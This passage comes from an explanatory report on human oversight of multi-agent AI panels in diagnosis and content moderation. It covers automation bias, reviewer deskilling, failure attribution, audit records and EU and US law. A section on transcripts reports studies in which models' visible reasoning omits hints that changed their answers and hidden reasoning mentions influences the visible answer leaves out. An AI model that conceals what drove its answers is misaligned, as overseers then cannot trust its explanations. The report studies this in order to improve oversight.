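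In 48 of these decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the AI's was wrong. When no source seemed to support the AI's answer, doctors kept their own 23 times out of 25. When a source did seem to support it, they kept their own only 8 times out of 23. These numbers are small, and some doctors may have judged the sources generously because the AI's answer had already persuaded them. But the finding fits other evidence. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which written explanations made physicians agree more with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

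It would therefore be better for a panel to also show its reviewer the best argument against its answer, although this could mislead the reviewer too. In the case of the man in intensive care, the dissenting radiologist agent was wrong but had a confidence of 0.986, so a doctor who saw that number might have overruled a correct diagnosis. Pointing the doctor to something they can check, such as whether the fluid appeared before or after the second operation, is more useful than giving a probability.

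### Do reviewers lose their skill?

A doctor who works with AI every day may get worse at working without it, and would then be less able to notice its errors. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced software to spot growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The 2025 study, which Sánchez appraises, covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without the software. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

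That is a worrying drop, but the researchers compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups of doctors. The patients may have differed, particularly if doctors chose when to switch the software on.

A Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used the software, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

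The Norwegian study was larger and planned in advance, but it had fewer doctors and excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In an earlier randomised trial, adenomas of 5 millimetres or less accounted for about half of the software's benefit, so a loss of skill at finding small growths might not have shown up in Norway. The two studies do not settle the question for colonoscopy, and spotting a growth on a screen is very different from working out a diagnosis. A hospital that introduces a panel could check whether its doctors are losing skill by having them diagnose some cases without the panel each month and tracking the results.

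### Designing the review

A common proposal is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. Green calls this promising, citing experiments in which it improved decisions. In a 2026 trial, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders, with AI as a first opinion for one group and a second opinion for the other. According to *AI Consilium*, both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources. This result doesn't show which order is better for catching wrong advice.

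Recording a view first is not enough protection by itself. Every doctor in the study by Chanda and colleagues did so, but when the AI was wrong, they still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers. A hospital can also use the record to count how often the panel changes a doctor's mind for the worse. To record a view, however, the doctor has to work through the whole case, which removes most of the time a panel saves.

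Warnings from other models helped doctors in one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and planted errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case. The light's colour depended on the average rating that three models from different families gave the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher for their reasoning than the others, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

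The trial can't show whether the traffic light or the benchmark figure produced the effect. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to spot, since the researchers inserted them into one model's advice. When a model makes a mistake on its own, other models often make it too, and the light would then be green. Even so, this is probably the best use of a second set of models tested with doctors so far, and a panel could adopt it by having models outside the panel rate its answer.

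Planting known errors can also measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If planted errors made up 2 per cent of the work, a moderator who does 480 reviews a day would see about 50 of them a week. Catching 30 of those would put the moderator's true detection rate between about 46 and 74 per cent. That is precise enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything, but not to rank colleagues. The software has to reveal each planted error before the decision takes effect. Practice cases would be safer in a hospital, because a false diagnosis in a real patient's record could reach someone who doesn't know it is false.

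None of the trials described here varied the reviewers' caseload, so they don't establish a safe limit. As a starting point, reviewers in the AMIE study needed about 60 per cent of the time a full consultation takes, so a doctor who can manage 12 text consultations in a session could review about 20 AMIE cases. A clinic that assigned 100 could not cite that study as evidence that its reviews work.

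### When the panel is better than its reviewer

A reviewer who is less accurate than the panel can still improve its results, but only by overruling it selectively. Let a be the share of cases the panel gets right, g the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and h the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The final accuracy is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)g,

so review improves accuracy only when (1 − a)g is greater than ah. Take a reviewer who corrects 30 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of right ones. With a panel that is right 80 per cent of the time, the reviewer raises accuracy to 82 per cent. With a panel that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same reviewer lowers it to about 92 per cent.

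The counts that Chanda and colleagues report make it possible to check this with real doctors.

| How the final answer is chosen | Right answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctors after seeing the AI's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| Accepting every AI answer | 644 | 87.5% |
| Choosing the right one whenever either was right | 692 | 94.0% |

The doctors' final answer was right in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, and wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right. Accepting every AI answer would have produced 36 fewer errors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in an older trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, about the same as the 74 per cent scored by doctors without it. Sánchez reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

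These results don't show that hospitals should remove the reviewer. The doctors had only the text that the AI had, whereas a doctor on a ward can examine the patient and question the family. The totals also count all errors equally, but preventing one fatal error is worth introducing two harmless ones. Hospitals rarely know that a panel is more accurate on their own patients, because most published scores come from patients elsewhere.

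The bottom row of the table shows how much could be gained if reviewers overrule the panel when it is wrong. They are most likely to do that when they have information the panel lacks, such as a finding from the examination, an error in the notes or a treatment the patient has refused. A hospital could let doctors overrule a well-tested panel immediately for these reasons, or when waiting would be dangerous. If a doctor has the same information as the panel but interprets it differently, a further test or a second doctor's opinion would be a better way to settle the disagreement.

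A moderator's advantage is likewise knowing the language or the people involved. Someone who knows the slang can correct the panel that dismissed the "dishwasher" meme, even if the panel is more accurate than that person on most posts. When people disagree about a post because their values differ, a moderator who disagrees with the panel isn't necessarily wrong.

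## Does the transcript of a debate explain the decision?

A transcript shows what each agent wrote and, if the software saves it, what each agent read. It is much weaker evidence of why the panel reached its decision. A model can leave out what influenced its answer, the agents' reasons taken together may not explain the panel's answer, and a failure may not be caused by any single agent.

Designers often present the discussion as an advantage over a single model because an auditor can read it. Lu and colleagues write that their panel's votes and rulings offer "transparent decision audits". In one case, the panel had to decide whether a patient had mastitis, an inflammation of the breast. Two specialists voted no because the patient had no signs of inflammation elsewhere in the body and scans showed no abscess. The infectious disease specialist voted yes because one area was red and swollen.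 The attending agent sided with the minority, reasoning that fever and abscesses appear only in more advanced cases.

That ruling gives an auditor more to dispute than a bare diagnosis would. But Lu and colleagues warn that the panel's apparent interpretability "should not be conflated with clinical validity", since a model's reasoning can be fluent but wrong. Even medically sound reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

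### Do the written reasons match what produced the answer?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what led a model to its answer. Under the demanding standard in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the explanation must identify every factor that mattered and correctly describe how those factors combined. An explanation can therefore be unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a doctor who orders a scan for fear of being sued, but writes "persistent headache" in the notes, has given an unfaithful explanation even if the patient does have a persistent headache.

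One way to test whether a model's reasoning explains its answer is to add something that could influence the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a professor's opinion. When a hint changed the answer, the models' reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The rate was lowest, at 35.5 per cent, for hints that pointed to an earlier answer. This is a bad sign for debates, where agents see earlier answers in every round.

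Many models now write hidden reasoning before the answer that users see. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong option that the hint favoured. In 55.4 per cent of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the hidden reasoning but not in the visible answer. In another 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither. The share of cases where only the hidden reasoning mentioned the hint was 19.6 per cent for one model and 94.7 per cent for another.

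These percentages are rough because Young searched for keywords such as "pattern" and "source", which can appear by chance, and because some models would have picked the same wrong option without a hint. But the gap is large, and a panel's transcript often contains only the visible answers.

Researchers can also test whether a stated reason affected a model's answer by removing it. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and list the clinical facts behind each answer. They then deleted one listed fact from the question and asked again. One question described a newborn with a heart defect, a cleft palate and a small jaw. Deleting the heart defect changed GPT-4o-mini's answer, but deleting the cleft palate and jaw did not, although the model had listed them as reasons. Only 23.3 per cent of the listed facts changed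 the answer when deleted. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a small study by Afolabi and colleagues that removed steps from models' medical reasoning one at a time. Only about a tenth of the steps affected the answer.

Deletion tests probably exaggerate the problem. If five findings all point to the same disease, removing one should not change the diagnosis, so a good doctor would also "fail" the test. Easy cases tend to have several findings that would each be enough, which may explain why, in the study by Bolla and colleagues, the reasons given for correct answers did worse (21 per cent) than those given for wrong ones (40 per cent). The hint experiments are more convincing because the researchers know what they added.

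Most of this evidence comes from models working alone. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) reviews research on the faithfulness of single models and notes that none of it covers panels. The closest evidence on debate comes from *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), in which two or three agents discussed 50 political and social questions. Before each turn, the software told the agent to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Agents told to be friendly reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of their replies, depending on the panel, while agents told to be hostile did so in 10 to 19 per cent. Yet in every kind of panel, more than 92 per cent of the agents' final choices matched their first.

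A reader of those transcripts would see arguments that mostly changed nothing, written in a tone the designer had chosen. Agents yielded much more often in some of the experiments on mathematics and general knowledge, many of which used small models. Qian's questions have no correct answer, so they resemble contested posts more than diagnoses.

Transcripts have one advantage over a single model's explanation. The other agents' arguments are part of the judge agent's input, so an auditor can remove one and run the judge again. Suppose a judge picks the brain injury in 18 of 20 runs with the neurosurgeon's argument and in 6 of 20 without it. The argument mattered, whatever the judge wrote about it. This test is better evidence than the written rationale, but it needs a record complete enough to repeat the decision.

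### Do the reasons add up to the outcome?

Even honest agents can produce a record that contradicts itself. Suppose a platform removes a post if it targets a protected group and demeans the people it targets, and otherwise leaves it up. A user writes that everyone at a certain church is a sheep. Agent A thinks the post meets both conditions. Agent B thinks it targets a religious group, but that "sheep" is mild teasing. Agent C thinks the word is demeaning, but that the target is one congregation, not a religion.

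| | Targets a protected group? | Demeans its target? | Remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent has applied the rule correctly to its own view of the post. But most agents think the post meets the first condition, most think it meets the second, and most think it should stay up, a combination the rule doesn't allow. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Changing the voting rule can't remove the problem altogether. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee consistent group judgements if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, gives all members equal weight and decides every question by the same method.

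If the platform counts the votes on removal, the post stays up, but no single reason for keeping it up has the support of most of the agents. The platform therefore has trouble explaining the decision to the person who reported the post, who may ask why. A language model asked to summarise the debate could easily give the plausible explanation that the post "does not demean anyone", even though only one of the three agents held that view.

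If the platform instead counts the votes on each condition and lets software apply the rule, it removes the post. It can send the user a statement of reasons that follows from the rule, but the user would not learn from it that two of the three agents wanted to keep the post. The outcome depends on which votes the designer chose to count, so the record has to include that choice.

How often would this happen? If three agents judge independently, and each accepts each condition with probability p, the chance of this contradiction is

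6p⁴(1 − p)².

The chance that the panel contradicts itself is about 4 per cent when p is 0.9 and 12 per cent when p is 0.6. Agents that share a base model would contradict themselves less often, because they tend to give the same answers. Adding independent agents can make a contradiction more likely. If 60 per cent of a large panel accepts each condition, only about 36 per cent accepts both, so the majority would almost always accept each condition but reject the two together. A panel that diagnoses a disease from a list of criteria can contradict itself in the same way, and a longer list makes this more likely.

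For moderation, voting on the conditions is usually better, because the platform has to justify a removal by its published rule. A person should look at the post whenever the two ways of counting give different results. The software can detect these cases if each agent answers the conditions separately instead of writing a single verdict.

A judge agent avoids the contradiction by giving one set of reasons for one answer, as the attending agent did in the mastitis case. But those are the judge's reasons, and the panel's members may not share them. Like any other model's explanation, the judge's may also misrepresent how it reached its answer.

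Agents can also agree on an answer for different reasons. In a study by Bolla and colleagues, pairs of models gave the same answer 81 per cent of the time but shared only 8.8 per cent of the facts they listed. The researchers conclude that such agreement is weak support for the answer, but their measure of overlap is too crude to show this. When they asked one model the same question repeatedly, its lists overlapped by only 3 to 13 per cent on average, so much of the difference between models may be wording.

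### Can an auditor find the agent that caused a failure?

If a panel misses a heart attack, the hospital will want to know what to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures by teams of agents doing tasks such as web research. Three experts spent 84 hours, nearly half an hour per failure, identifying the agent and the step responsible. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first judgements.

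The researchers then asked language models to do the same job. The best method for finding the agent at fault was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for finding the step where the error occurred was right 14.2 per cent of the time. Newer methods do considerably better. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), a model first maps which agent passed what to whom, then traces the error backwards through the map. In *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a model estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, then checks only the most likely of these links to see whether an agent misread a correct source or repeated an existing mistake. One of the tests of BLADE used agents that debate.

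Better records help too. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared logs of what the agents wrote with records that also included what each agent had read and how the system was set up.

| Failures examined | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, runs of up to 10 steps | 71.2% | 55.2% |
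| Bakish and colleagues, runs of up to 130 steps | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Guo and colleagues, debating agents | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' output only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record | 66% | 30% |

Bakish and colleagues used the failures that Zhang and colleagues had collected, so their results show real progress. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the designers of the collection used in the debate test took successful runs, planted one error in each and kept the runs that then failed. Each of those failures was caused by a single error, which may not be true of a real failure.

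Raw scores can also overstate how well a method works. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied customer-service failures for which a rule that always blamed the last step could match most of the labels without reading anything. When they replayed 596 failures, only 66 had a step after which success was no longer possible. In most of the others, the agent had given up.

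Panels that vote raise a problem that better tools can't solve. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they attribute the failure to the earliest such error. If two of three agents that vote without discussion are wrong, correcting either one would fix the result, so the failure is attributed to whichever answered first. If all three are wrong, correcting one still leaves two votes for the wrong answer, so no single error is decisive. Agents that share a base model are prone to this kind of failure, and the auditor should then look for the cause in the model, the instructions or the case notes.

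Definitions also differ over whether to blame the agent that made a mistake or the one that should have caught it. Suppose a radiologist agent misreads a scan, and a judge agent that is supposed to check the reading misses the error. By their definitions, Zhang and colleagues would blame the radiologist agent, while Chen and colleagues would blame the judge, because the panel could still have recovered until the judge missed the error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several answers can be right at once and that methods should report all the plausible ones, with a reason for each.

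These tools are more useful for repairing a panel than for assigning blame in a single case. Zhang and colleagues' methods were often wrong about individual failures, but all of them correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one widely used system. A hospital with a few hundred recorded errors could use them to decide which agent's role to rewrite, but it should not rely on them when telling a family which supplier's model missed the diagnosis.

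### What a useful record contains

A record should let an auditor repeat the decision and see where the agents differed. For each case, it should include:

- the version and settings of every model, and the version of the orchestrator;
- each agent's instructions and everything it read, including any documents it looked up;
- each agent's answer before it saw anyone else's;
- every change of answer, with any evidence that was new at that point;
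- any dissent that remained at the end;
- the aggregation rule and any ruling by a judge agent;
- what the human reviewer saw, what they changed and why.

Saving the inputs is essential. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 per cent of the failures collected by Zhang and colleagues, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the agents' output alone. With the inputs, an auditor can also delete an argument and run the judge again. This works only while the supplier still offers the same version of the model, so the hospital should do it quickly after a serious error.

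Recording new evidence beside each change of answer shows when agents concede without a basis. *TRACE* (2026) proposes such a log, which tracks the panel's view after every turn and the evidence admitted during that turn. It would have flagged the debate in which two agents switched from "pleasure" to "laughter" without learning anything new. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that agents can converge while facts and differing views drop out of their discussion, so a record of only the final round may omit the evidence against the answer.

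Hidden reasoning is worth saving where the supplier provides it, because Young found that it mentions influences that the visible answer omits. It can also be incomplete, so an auditor should treat it as a source of leads to investigate.

#### Privacy and storage

The prompts are the most useful part of the record, but also the most sensitive. If five agents debate for three rounds, a log of every prompt may contain 15 copies of a patient's notes. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) want agents' reviews of their own work to be logged and auditable, but also list privacy as a concern wherever agents store information about patients over time. Removing names helps only a little, because anyone who knew the man in intensive care could recognise him from the description of a fifty-year-old who had two brain operations and became an organ donor.

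A hospital can reduce the risk by keeping the notes only in the patient's medical record and having the panel's log link to the exact version that each agent read. It can also restrict who may open the full log and set a date for deleting it. But a patient may discover a missed cancer years later, after the evidence of how the panel missed it has been deleted. Platforms have a similar problem when a user deletes a post that the panel has judged, because reviewers may still need the post for an appeal or audit.

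A large platform can easily afford to store the text of its moderation debates. He and colleagues' panel used 11,710 tokens per item. At roughly four bytes per token, a million items a day would produce about 47 gigabytes of text, or 17 terabytes a year. Storing video would cost much more. If each item were a ten-megabyte clip, the platform would have to keep 10 terabytes a day, about 200 times as much.

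A platform could keep a short record of every decision, with the model versions, votes, rule and outcome, and save the full material for a random sample and for disputed cases. It can't know which users will appeal, so it would need to keep the full material for every case until the deadline for appeals has passed.

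## What human oversight does the law require?

As of December 2026, the clearest human oversight rule in force for AI panels is in the European Union, where a platform may let software remove a post but must involve a person in deciding the user's complaint. The EU's AI Act also contains detailed oversight rules for medical panels, but most don't start until August 2028. The United States has no general rule of this kind in either field, though it exempts some diagnostic software from device regulation if a clinician can check the basis of its advice.

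### When a diagnostic panel is a medical device in the EU

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. An AI panel that a company sells for diagnosing patients is therefore a device, but a general chatbot doesn't become one when a doctor types symptoms into it. A notice telling doctors to confirm every answer doesn't exempt the panel, because the regulation also covers software that only provides information for a diagnosis.

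Such software belongs to class IIa, unless the decisions it informs could cause a serious decline in someone's health (class IIb) or death or irreversible harm (class III). A literal reading of this rule puts a panel that might mistake a heart attack for heartburn in class III. In all three classes, the company must involve an independent assessor, called a notified body, before it can sell the device.

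That assessment also brings the panel under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Annex I covers medical devices, so a commercial diagnostic panel will normally be high-risk. This could change, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to take medical devices out of the part of the list to which the Act applies in full, and to relax the device classes for software.

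A hospital that builds a panel for its own patients faces lighter rules. Device law lets hospitals make their own devices without review by a notified body if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. A panel built under this exemption therefore probably isn't high-risk under Article 6's product test.

An AI panel could still be high-risk because of what it does. *Annex III* of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A panel that decides who sees a doctor first would be on the list whoever built it, even if a nurse confirmed each decision. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems on this list, not as a factor in whether a system is high-risk.

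### What the 2026 changes postponed

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for products such as medical devices. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

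A commercial triage panel could be in both groups. In that case, the amended Act requires the assessment for medical devices, but its article on dates has no rule for systems in both groups, so a careful supplier would plan for 2027.

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of an old system, so a company could keep selling an unchanged panel for years. But few panels will stay unchanged for that long. Microsoft's panel went through three base models in about a year, and replacing the model behind every agent would be hard to call a minor change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they haven't changed, which may affect public hospitals.

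The Commission must also decide by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it can limit because product law already gives equal protection. It may limit the articles on logs and on designing for human oversight, but not the article on the hospital's duties.

Some of the Act already applies. Suppliers, hospitals and platforms must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although since July they no longer have to ensure any particular level of it. A supplier whose system interacts directly with patients must make sure those patients know it is an AI.

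### What the AI Act will require

*Article 12* will require a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. It must also provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", but the text doesn't settle what that means for panels. A supplier could argue that the patient's notes, the final diagnosis and the software version are enough. A regulator could reply that nobody can trace a panel's mistake without each agent's answers. The regulator would have the better argument, because the full record makes it much easier to find the source of a failure.

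Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

The article requires oversight to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. It doesn't require anyone to approve each diagnosis, so checking a sample could be enough for a low-risk use. Separate confirmation by two people is required only for decisions based on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, and even there the Act makes exceptions.

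Making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice misled even doctors trained to question AI output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) adds a legal objection. The Act makes suppliers responsible for enabling awareness, but an awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and over-reliance also comes from the setting in which people work. For example, a supplier that puts a warning on the screen still can't give a doctor more than two minutes per patient.

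The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets out the duties of the hospital, which controls the doctor's time. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the supplier's instructions, and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum is short for medicine, where mistakes can surface years later.

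"Support" is probably the most useful word in the article. A hospital that gave one doctor 100 panel diagnoses to approve in a morning would have trouble arguing that it had supported her. But the article sets no maximum caseload, and it doesn't require the hospital to test whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Mukundan and colleagues propose a stricter approach, in which an institution would state exactly what it claims an AI output shows, give its evidence, and set out what happens if the evidence fails. For example, the institution might have to restrict the system's use or reconsider past decisions.

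The Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them covers only the uses in Annex III. Patients will have to be told if a triage panel sends them to the back of the queue, but this article doesn't require anyone to tell them if their doctor consults a diagnostic panel.

The maker of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model for it, so a panel that uses several companies' models will need several agreements. Each must cover the information and technical access the maker needs to comply with the law. A panel maker could use these agreements to secure notice of model updates and continued access to old versions, which are needed to rerun a disputed case.

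### The American exemption for software that doctors can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and Congress passed a law in 2016 that exempts some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, is the current guidance on how the agency interprets that law. The guidance isn't binding, but the law's four conditions are, and software must meet all of them:

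- it doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory equipment, or patterns such as a heart tracing;
- it works with medical information, such as symptoms, written reports and individual test results;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient;
- it lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

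Small design choices can determine whether a panel is exempt. A panel is a device if its radiologist agent reads the scan itself, but it can be exempt if the agent reads a human radiologist's written report. The FDA treats a single blood result as information but repeated measurements as a pattern. One of its examples of a device is software that uses a day's troponin readings to estimate the size of a heart attack. A panel that analysed a whole series of readings to avoid the mistake models made in the Boston chest-pain test might therefore lose its exemption.

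A ranked list of possible diagnoses easily fits the exemption. The FDA also says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt. For a diagnosis, this means the alternatives must be highly improbable. The panel that diagnosed the man who had fluid in his lungs probably wouldn't have met that standard, because its radiologist agent was still arguing for a different disease at the end.

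Many of the uses that developers have in mind are too urgent for the software to be exempt from regulation as a device. The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to be independently reviewable, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. It also notes that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. Software that looks for a possible heart attack in written ECG reports and blood results is therefore a device, even though it doesn't process the raw signal. A panel for emergency triage would almost certainly be a device too.

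#### Can a doctor review a debate?

That leaves panels that help with less urgent cases, such as a patient who has had unexplained weight loss for months. If five agents each write 300 words in each of three rounds, the transcript comes to 4,500 words, which takes about 19 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. That is longer than the doctors in Microsoft's first study spent on an average case.

Handing over the transcript would therefore do little to meet the fourth condition. The FDA recommends that software put the information most relevant to the decision first, make further detail available and avoid "information overload". It also recommends showing clinicians how the software applied its logic to each patient, and which expected information was missing or unusual.

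A one-page summary could meet much of this requirement. It could list the findings for and against each diagnosis, link each finding to the patient's notes, name the guidelines the panel used, and show which agents disagreed and what test would settle the matter. A doctor could check all of that without reading the debate. Models' stated reasons are often unfaithful, so the summary might not describe what led the panel to its answer, but a doctor can still judge whether the stated reasons justify the diagnosis.

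The FDA also recommends telling clinicians about the data behind the software, so that they can judge whether it suits their patients. In one of the agency's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The doctor has plenty of time, and the developers disclose on the label that they trained the program on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA still considers it a device, because the doctor can't see which information it took from the record, how the training and test data differed, or which factors most influenced its advice.

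Panels that run on commercial language models have the same problem, and it is usually worse. The panels' makers can publish test results for different groups of patients, but they generally don't know what was in the base model's training data. They could argue that the law is about the basis for a recommendation, and that a doctor who can trace each reason to the notes and a published guideline has that basis. The guidance does allow alternative approaches. But on a strict reading of the mammogram example, few of today's panels would qualify for the exemption, and a company that relies on it is taking a risk.

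A panel that fails the test counts as a device, so its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte describes the January changes as part of a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without that review.

The American exemption treats a doctor's ability to check the software as a reason not to regulate it as a device, while the European rules regulate the software anyway and treat the doctor as an additional safeguard. The European approach fits the evidence on human review better, because reviewers miss too many errors for their review to replace testing of the panel itself. But the American approach has the advantage of giving companies a strong commercial reason to make their software's advice easy to check.

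### Moderation under the Digital Services Act

The AI Act's high-risk list has no entry for content moderation. The closest entries cover AI that helps courts apply the law, similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, and AI intended to influence elections or how people vote. A panel that removes false claims about polling stations might affect an election, but it isn't intended to influence one. Articles 12, 14 and 26 therefore don't apply to an ordinary moderation panel.

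The dispute-resolution entry probably doesn't cover a panel used in moderation disputes outside the platform. EU users can take a dispute to an independent certified body, which might use a panel to help it decide. But the Act's preamble limits the entry to proceedings with legal effects for the parties, and these bodies' decisions aren't binding.

The main law on content moderation is the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. It lets a platform use software both to find posts and to decide what happens to them, so an AI panel can remove a post without a person looking at it first. The platform's duties concern what it tells people and how it handles their objections.

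A platform that removes, hides or demotes a user's post for breaking the law or the platform's rules must normally give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts, the law or rule in question, why the post broke it, and how to challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether software found the post or took part in the decision. The exceptions are narrow, and the main one is bulk commercial spam. A platform may have trouble meeting this duty if its AI panel counts only final votes and the agents had different reasons for their votes.

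The platform must also tell anyone who reports a post as illegal what it decided and whether it used software to decide. If a panel wrongly clears the post, as happened with the "dishwasher" meme, the person who reported it can complain, just as the author of a removed post can.

In the EU, users have at least six months to complain about a moderation decision, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". A panel such as Aetheria could therefore advise on complaints but could not decide them alone. Because the rule applies to the decisions on complaints, a person should contribute to each one, and having one manager watch a dashboard of the panel's results would probably not be enough.

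Reviewing complaints properly takes a lot of people. A platform that makes ten million decisions a day and receives complaints about 1 per cent of them has 100,000 complaints to decide. At one minute each, that is a day's work for about 208 people. At ten minutes each, which is closer to what a difficult post needs, it would take more than 2,000 people. The law sets no minimum review time, so a platform can save money by giving its reviewers less time for each complaint.

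Platforms must also publish a report on their automated moderation at least once a year, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by language. Those breakdowns could help test what Meta's employees said about its AI's mistakes in languages other than English. Small companies are exempt from the reports and the complaints system, but they must still give reasons.

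A published error rate means little unless the platform explains how it found the errors. For example, a platform might remove a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If users complain about 5 per cent of the wrongful removals and reviewers uphold 80 per cent of those complaints, the platform reverses 4,000 removals. Counting reversals would give an error rate of 0.4 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. Checking a random sample of removed posts would come much closer.

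Very large platforms must also assess and reduce the wider risks of their services and pay for independent audits. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission starts from these assessments and audits when it examines AI built into such a platform. A platform that replaced most of its moderators with an AI panel would be expected to cover the change in its assessments and audits.

#### The United States

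American federal law has no equivalent of these duties. A platform can remove a lawful post without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and it can let a panel make the decision alone. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Texas and Florida that, among other things, required large platforms to explain removals. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but said that the First Amendment can protect how platforms select and arrange users' posts in a feed. A federal law requiring human review of complaints would probably face a similar challenge.

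The main recent exception concerns intimate images published without consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law doesn't require a person to look at the request, and the short deadline may encourage platforms to automate.

### When a person's approval doesn't count

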